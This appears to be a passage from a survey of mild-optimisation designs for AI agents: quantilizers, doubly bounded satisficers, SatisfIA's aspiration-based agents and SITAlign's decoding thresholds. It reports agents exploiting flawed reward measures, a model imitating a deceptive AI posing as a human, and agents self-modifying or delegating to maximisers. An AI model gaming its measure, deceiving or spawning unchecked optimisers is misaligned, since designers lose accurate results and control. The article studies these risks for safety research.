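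Carey then tested quantilizers in three computer games, giving the agents a flawed measure of success in each. In Mountain Car, the measure was how far right the car was, but the aim was to finish quickly. In Hopper, it was how far a one-legged robot leaned forward, but the aim was to move forward without falling. In Video Pinball, it was the game score, but the designer did not want the agent to score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing: 901 for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball.

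Agents trained to maximise the flawed measures exploited them in all three games. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than these agents on the true aim in each game. But compared with agents that imitated the recordings, they did clearly better only in Hopper, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two games. Video Pinball was the only game for which the theory gave any guarantee. Carey's quantilizers only approximated the ideal ones, because they learned from a limited number of recordings.

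### Where a trusted distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, but raises the question of where a trusted distribution of actions would come from. The source matters because, in the paperclip example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would seize the factory every time if 1% of people would do so.

One candidate is a language model trained on human writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes asking such a model how a good person would do a task, generating many answers and keeping the best. If the model generates n answers, the chosen one must be among them, so any given answer is at most n times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the model generated only one. Expected harm is therefore multiplied by at most n, a bound much like Taylor's.

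The post is pessimistic about this approach. Drawing more samples produces more capable answers, but also makes the model more likely to imitate something its designers didn't want, such as a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. Picking the best of 1,000 answers also takes 1,000 times as much computing as generating one. A commenter replied that the approach should be compared with agents that don't imitate people at all, and that developers could avoid most of the extra computing by training a second model on the selected answers. The commenter was more worried that the training data might be unsafe to begin with. In that case the bound would still hold, but it would limit harm only to a multiple of an already large amount.

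### Repeated choices and groups of quantilizers

The bound applies to a single draw and weakens over a series of draws. Suppose that a harmful scheme takes ten steps and that a person would take each step 10% of the time, completing the scheme once in ten billion attempts. If each step ranks in the top 10% when the quantilizer reaches it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all ten and completes the scheme every time. Its probability of completing the scheme is 10¹⁰, or (1/q)¹⁰, times the person's.

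The designer can avoid this by having the agent draw a whole plan at once, which restores the 1/q bound. But the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations the agent may face, so searching them soon becomes impractical. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to repeated decisions by assuming that costs are independent, and shows how to compute the agent's policy in polynomial time. That assumption excludes schemes like the one above, in which each step is harmless unless the others follow.

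Groups have the same problem. Suppose five trading programs each have a trusted distribution in which selling everything has a probability of 1%, and the market crashes only if all five sell at once. Programs that independently imitate this distribution would cause a crash once in ten billion rounds on average. If selling ranks in the top 10%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 sells with a probability of 10%, so five independent quantilizers would cause a crash once in 100,000 rounds. Five quantilizers that share the same random numbers would cause one every ten rounds.

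If each program instead caused separate harm, the total would still be at most 1/q times the original. A regulator who approved each program based on its individual bound would miss only the harm that depends on several programs acting together.

Every finite game played by quantilizers has an equilibrium. Each quantilizer maximises its expected payoff over the mixed strategies that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as its trusted distribution does. These strategies form a convex set, so Nash's fixed-point argument still works, provided that quantilizers may break ties in any way. Like Nash's theorem, this doesn't show that the players would find an equilibrium by learning.

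In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the trusted distribution assigns cooperation a 90% probability. Defecting always ranks higher, so a quantilizer with q = 0.5 defects 20% of the time, whatever the other player does. Two such quantilizers average 2.76 each, compared with 2.89 for two imitators and 1 for two maximisers. With q = 0.1, both quantilizers defect every time. A maximiser playing against the q = 0.5 quantilizer averages 4.2, while the quantilizer averages 0.2, because a quantilizer that plays single rounds cannot punish defection.

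### A floor and a ceiling

Armstrong, who had argued that satisficers tend to become maximisers, later described a doubly bounded satisficer in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*. This agent accepts any policy whose expected utility lies between two bounds. Turning itself into a maximiser would usually push its expected utility above the upper bound.

In Armstrong's example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it chooses as its utility. If it has to average about ½, it can choose at random. If it has to average about ⅔, it must take the larger number every time, as a maximiser would, because ⅔ is the highest average possible.

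A third policy takes the larger number when both are above ½ and otherwise chooses blindly. Armstrong calculated its average as 19/48, but it can't be lower than the ½ from choosing blindly. When both numbers are above ½, the larger averages 5/6, so the correct figure is

¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48.

The slip doesn't affect the argument, which is that such an agent may follow a policy that maximises no natural utility function.

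This agent can also have a reason to avoid information. Suppose it needs to average exactly ½ but always takes the larger number when it can see both. Looking at the numbers would raise its average to ⅔, so it does better to choose before looking. If it could change this habit, it would have no reason to avoid looking.

The ceiling applies only to the expected value, so the agent can satisfy it and still cause extreme outcomes. If a maximiser would bring about a utility of 1 and a minimiser a utility of 0, the agent can reach an expected utility of ½ by tossing a coin to decide which one to build. *Aspiration-based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* gives a climate example, in which an agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between an ice age and runaway warming, with the probabilities set so that the expected temperature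 matches the target.

### Passing a target from one decision to the next

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig, designs agents that meet such targets by less extreme means. It calls a target range an aspiration. One of its examples is to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing the world's GDP. The project distinguishes aspiring from satisficing, in which the agent still has an objective where more is better but stops early. An aspiration can concern a quantity such as temperature, where neither more nor less is better in general.

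In a shopping example from the project, a household robot can walk to the market and be certain of arriving, take a bus that arrives before closing time with probability ⅔, or stay at home. At the market, it buys either three or six apples. The table shows the expected number of apples for each first action and planned purchase.

| First action | Lowest expected number | Highest expected number |
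|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the household wants between three and four apples on average. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, worked out how an agent can pass such a range along:

1. For each action, the agent shifts the target range until it fits within what that action can achieve, and shrinks it if necessary.
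2. It chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, for which the average of these new ranges lies within the original target.
3. Once it sees the result, it finds where the middle of its target lay within the action's achievable range, and moves to the same relative position in the range that is achievable now. It keeps the width of the target unless it has to shrink it to fit.

If the robot takes the bus, it can expect between 2 and 4 apples, so its target of 3 to 4 already fits. The middle of that target, 3.5, is three-quarters of the way from 2 to 4. If the robot reaches the market, it can get between 3 and 6 apples. Three-quarters of the way along that range is 5.25, so its new target is 4.75 to 5.75. It can average 5.25 by buying six apples with probability ¾ and three otherwise. If the bus is late, it gets nothing. Over the whole trip it can expect ⅔ × 5.25 = 3.5 apples, as the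 household wanted.

If the robot walks, its target at the market stays at 3 to 4 apples, so it buys six apples at most a third of the time. If it takes the bus, it sometimes fails to reach the market, so it has to compensate by buying more when it does.

Heitzig and colleagues prove that the agent always meets its target in expectation if the target is achievable at the start and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof works because the rescaling preserves the average at every step. But the result on any one day can fall short of that average. The robot that takes the bus averages 3.5 apples, but it comes home with none a third of the time, three a sixth of the time and six half of the time.

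The guarantee also doesn't limit how extreme the chosen actions are. The basic algorithm can use any pair of actions in which one falls short of the target and the other exceeds it, including a dangerous pair. Its safety therefore depends on how the agent chooses among these pairs.

### Several aspirations and the choice among policies

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* points out that usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, maximises a given objective, while a large set of policies meets a target range. An agent can search this set for policies that are safer by some other standard.

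Dima and colleagues extended the method to several quantities. A household might ask for ten pieces of fruit, any mix of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. For d quantities, the agent looks for d + 1 reference policies whose expected results surround a point in the target. With two quantities, such as apples and money, the three expected results are the corners of a triangle, and the agent can achieve any expected result inside it by mixing the policies.

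The quantities can also be probabilities. A designer could require at least a 95% chance that the task succeeds and at most a 0.1% chance that anyone gets hurt. This builds into the goal the limit on harm that the automated tractors needed, but the limit covers only harms that the designer lists and the agent predicts correctly.

For harms that nobody has listed, Dima and colleagues suggest several general criteria:

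- **Variance:** the agent prefers actions that keep results close to their average. In the shopping example, this counts in favour of walking.
- **Disordering potential:** the agent avoids situations from which it could make the future very unpredictable, whether through a fault or on purpose. If its actions have certain results, this is the logarithm of the number of courses the future could take. A robot with eight possible courses scores 3 bits, and one that acquires master keys and can then choose among 1,024 courses scores 10.
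- **Deviation from a default policy:** the agent stays close to a policy learned, for example, from watching people. This criterion does much the same job as a quantilizer's trusted distribution.

They advise against minimising any of these criteria outright, because that would bring back extreme optimisation. Instead, the agent adds the criteria into a loss and chooses an action at random, giving actions with a higher loss a lower probability. They argue that a random choice among adequate actions is very unlikely to be harmful in some special way. This is plausible for an agent buying apples, but less so for one doing a hard task if most of the plans that could succeed involve taking control of large resources.

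Their numerical tests measured how many attempts it took to find reference policies in randomly generated decision trees. This number grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities, and they conjecture that the pattern holds more widely. They also mention preliminary single-quantity experiments in which agents learned by trial and error instead of planning from a known model. Published tests of whether the safety criteria prevent harm are hard to find.

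The approach also doesn't fit current AI systems easily. SatisfIA's researchers assume that programmers write the decision rule by hand and keep it separate from the agent's model of the world. That assumption excludes a single neural network that learns both, such as a language model acting on its own.

### Thresholds for what a language model writes

Developers can apply thresholds to a language model while it generates an answer. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) introduces SITAlign, which maximises one score, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum. The scores come from reward models, which are separate networks trained to rate answers. Because the language model needs no retraining, developers can set different thresholds for different users.

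Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, SITAlign takes ten candidates and estimates the scores that an answer continuing from each would receive. It then raises the probability of a candidate z according to

new probability ∝ old probability × exp[(Q₁(z) + λ₂Q₂(z) + …)/β].

Here Q₁ is the expected main score, Q₂ is the expected secondary score and β controls how far the result may move from the original model. The weight λ₂ is zero if the threshold is already exceeded, and otherwise rises until the threshold is met.

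For example, suppose two candidates start out equally likely and β is 1. The first has an expected helpfulness of 2 and an expected harmlessness of −14, and the second has 1 and −8. With helpfulness alone, the first candidate would have a probability of 73%, and the average harmlessness across both would be −12.4. If the threshold is −12, λ₂ has to rise to about 0.05, which lowers that probability to 67% and brings the average to −12. The more harmful candidate is still chosen two times out of three because the constraint applies to the average, not to each answer.

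The threshold of −12 comes from a small experiment in which harmlessness scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of answers scoring −12 or above to be harmless, so up to a tenth of the answers that meet the threshold might be harmful, at least in GPT-4's judgement.

The main tests used three models, at least two with about seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a baseline model, and the win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which it judged the new answer at least as good. SITAlign had to reach a rate of 50% on the secondary score. It beat MOD, a method that maximises a weighted sum of the scores, on helpfulness by 22.3% when the secondary score was harmlessness and by about 10% when it was humour. MOD did better on the secondary scores, as expected, since it keeps optimising them.

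As the threshold rose, the secondary score improved and then levelled off, while helpfulness declined. This supports the idea that a developer gains little by maximising a secondary score. It doesn't show that 50% is enough for harmlessness, where a single bad answer may matter more than the average.

The method's theoretical bounds measure how far it falls short of the ideal balance between the main score and the constraints. They don't guarantee that the method meets each threshold, since it estimates both λ₂ and the future scores. Because it still maximises helpfulness, it could also exploit flaws in the helpfulness score. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds reduce this over-optimisation.

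### What restraint costs

A quantilizer can't do better than the best actions in its trusted distribution, so it is poorly suited to tasks that people can't already do. An aspiration-based agent can aim for anything its model predicts is achievable, but its designer has to know what target to set. SITAlign gives up the least optimisation because it restrains only the secondary goals.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limits on the amount of optimisation because they weaken an agent's planning and execution on every task, risky or not. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead an agent plans, and cites experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which language-model agents trained this way, with approval of each step, avoided multi-step cheating.

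Carey's quantilizers scored lower than the maximisers on the flawed measures but higher on the true aims. Limiting optimisation can improve performance when the designer's measure is badly wrong, but only reduces it when the measure is accurate. A designer often won't know whether the measure is accurate until the agent has acted.

### Self-modification and delegation

MIRI argues that a quantilizer can avoid building a maximiser if that action is very unlikely under its trusted distribution. If people would do it once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most once in 100,000. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance is at most 1%, compared with 63% for the satisficer in the previous section that picked such a plan once in 1,000 decisions. The bound is weaker if the trusted distribution describes software engineers, who may build optimisers routinely.

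An aspiration-based agent that became a maximiser would usually overshoot its target range, but it could still hand the task to a maximiser with a different objective, such as the probability of staying in the range. SatisfIA's researchers have so far treated a rule against causing other agents to maximise as outside the project's scope. SITAlign is applied from outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the model to keep it in place. But if the model's output were a program that launched a maximiser, only a reward model that detected the danger could make that output less likely.

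### Behaviour towards other agents

An upper limit on expected payoff can make an agent less exploitative. Suppose an aspiration-based agent wants an expected payoff between 2.5 and 3.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a player who always cooperates, it can defect at most a quarter of the time, because defecting more often would raise its expected payoff above 3.5. A satisficer with a threshold of 2.5 and no upper limit could defect every time. Two aspiration-based agents with this range can also settle on mutual cooperation, which gives each a payoff of 3.

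But an upper limit can create conflicts that maximisers with compatible goals wouldn't have. If one agent must keep a room between 18 and 19 degrees and another must keep it between 22 and 23, no temperature satisfies both. Although both targets are modest, each agent can reach its own only by overpowering the other, so one may keep turning up the heating while the other turns up the cooling.

Other agents also weaken the guarantee for aspirations, because it requires a correct model of how the world responds, and other agents may change their behaviour as they learn. If the agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates, expecting the other player to do the same, but the other player has switched to defecting, the agent gets 0 instead of 3.

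These designs have little experimental support. Taylor's bound applies to a single quantilizer, and Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The aspiration guarantee applies to a single agent in a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. The tests by Carey, the tests by Dima and colleagues, and the tests of SITAlign each involved one agent at a time. Experiments that put quantilizers or SatisfIA's agents into games with one another, or with maximisers, are hard to find.
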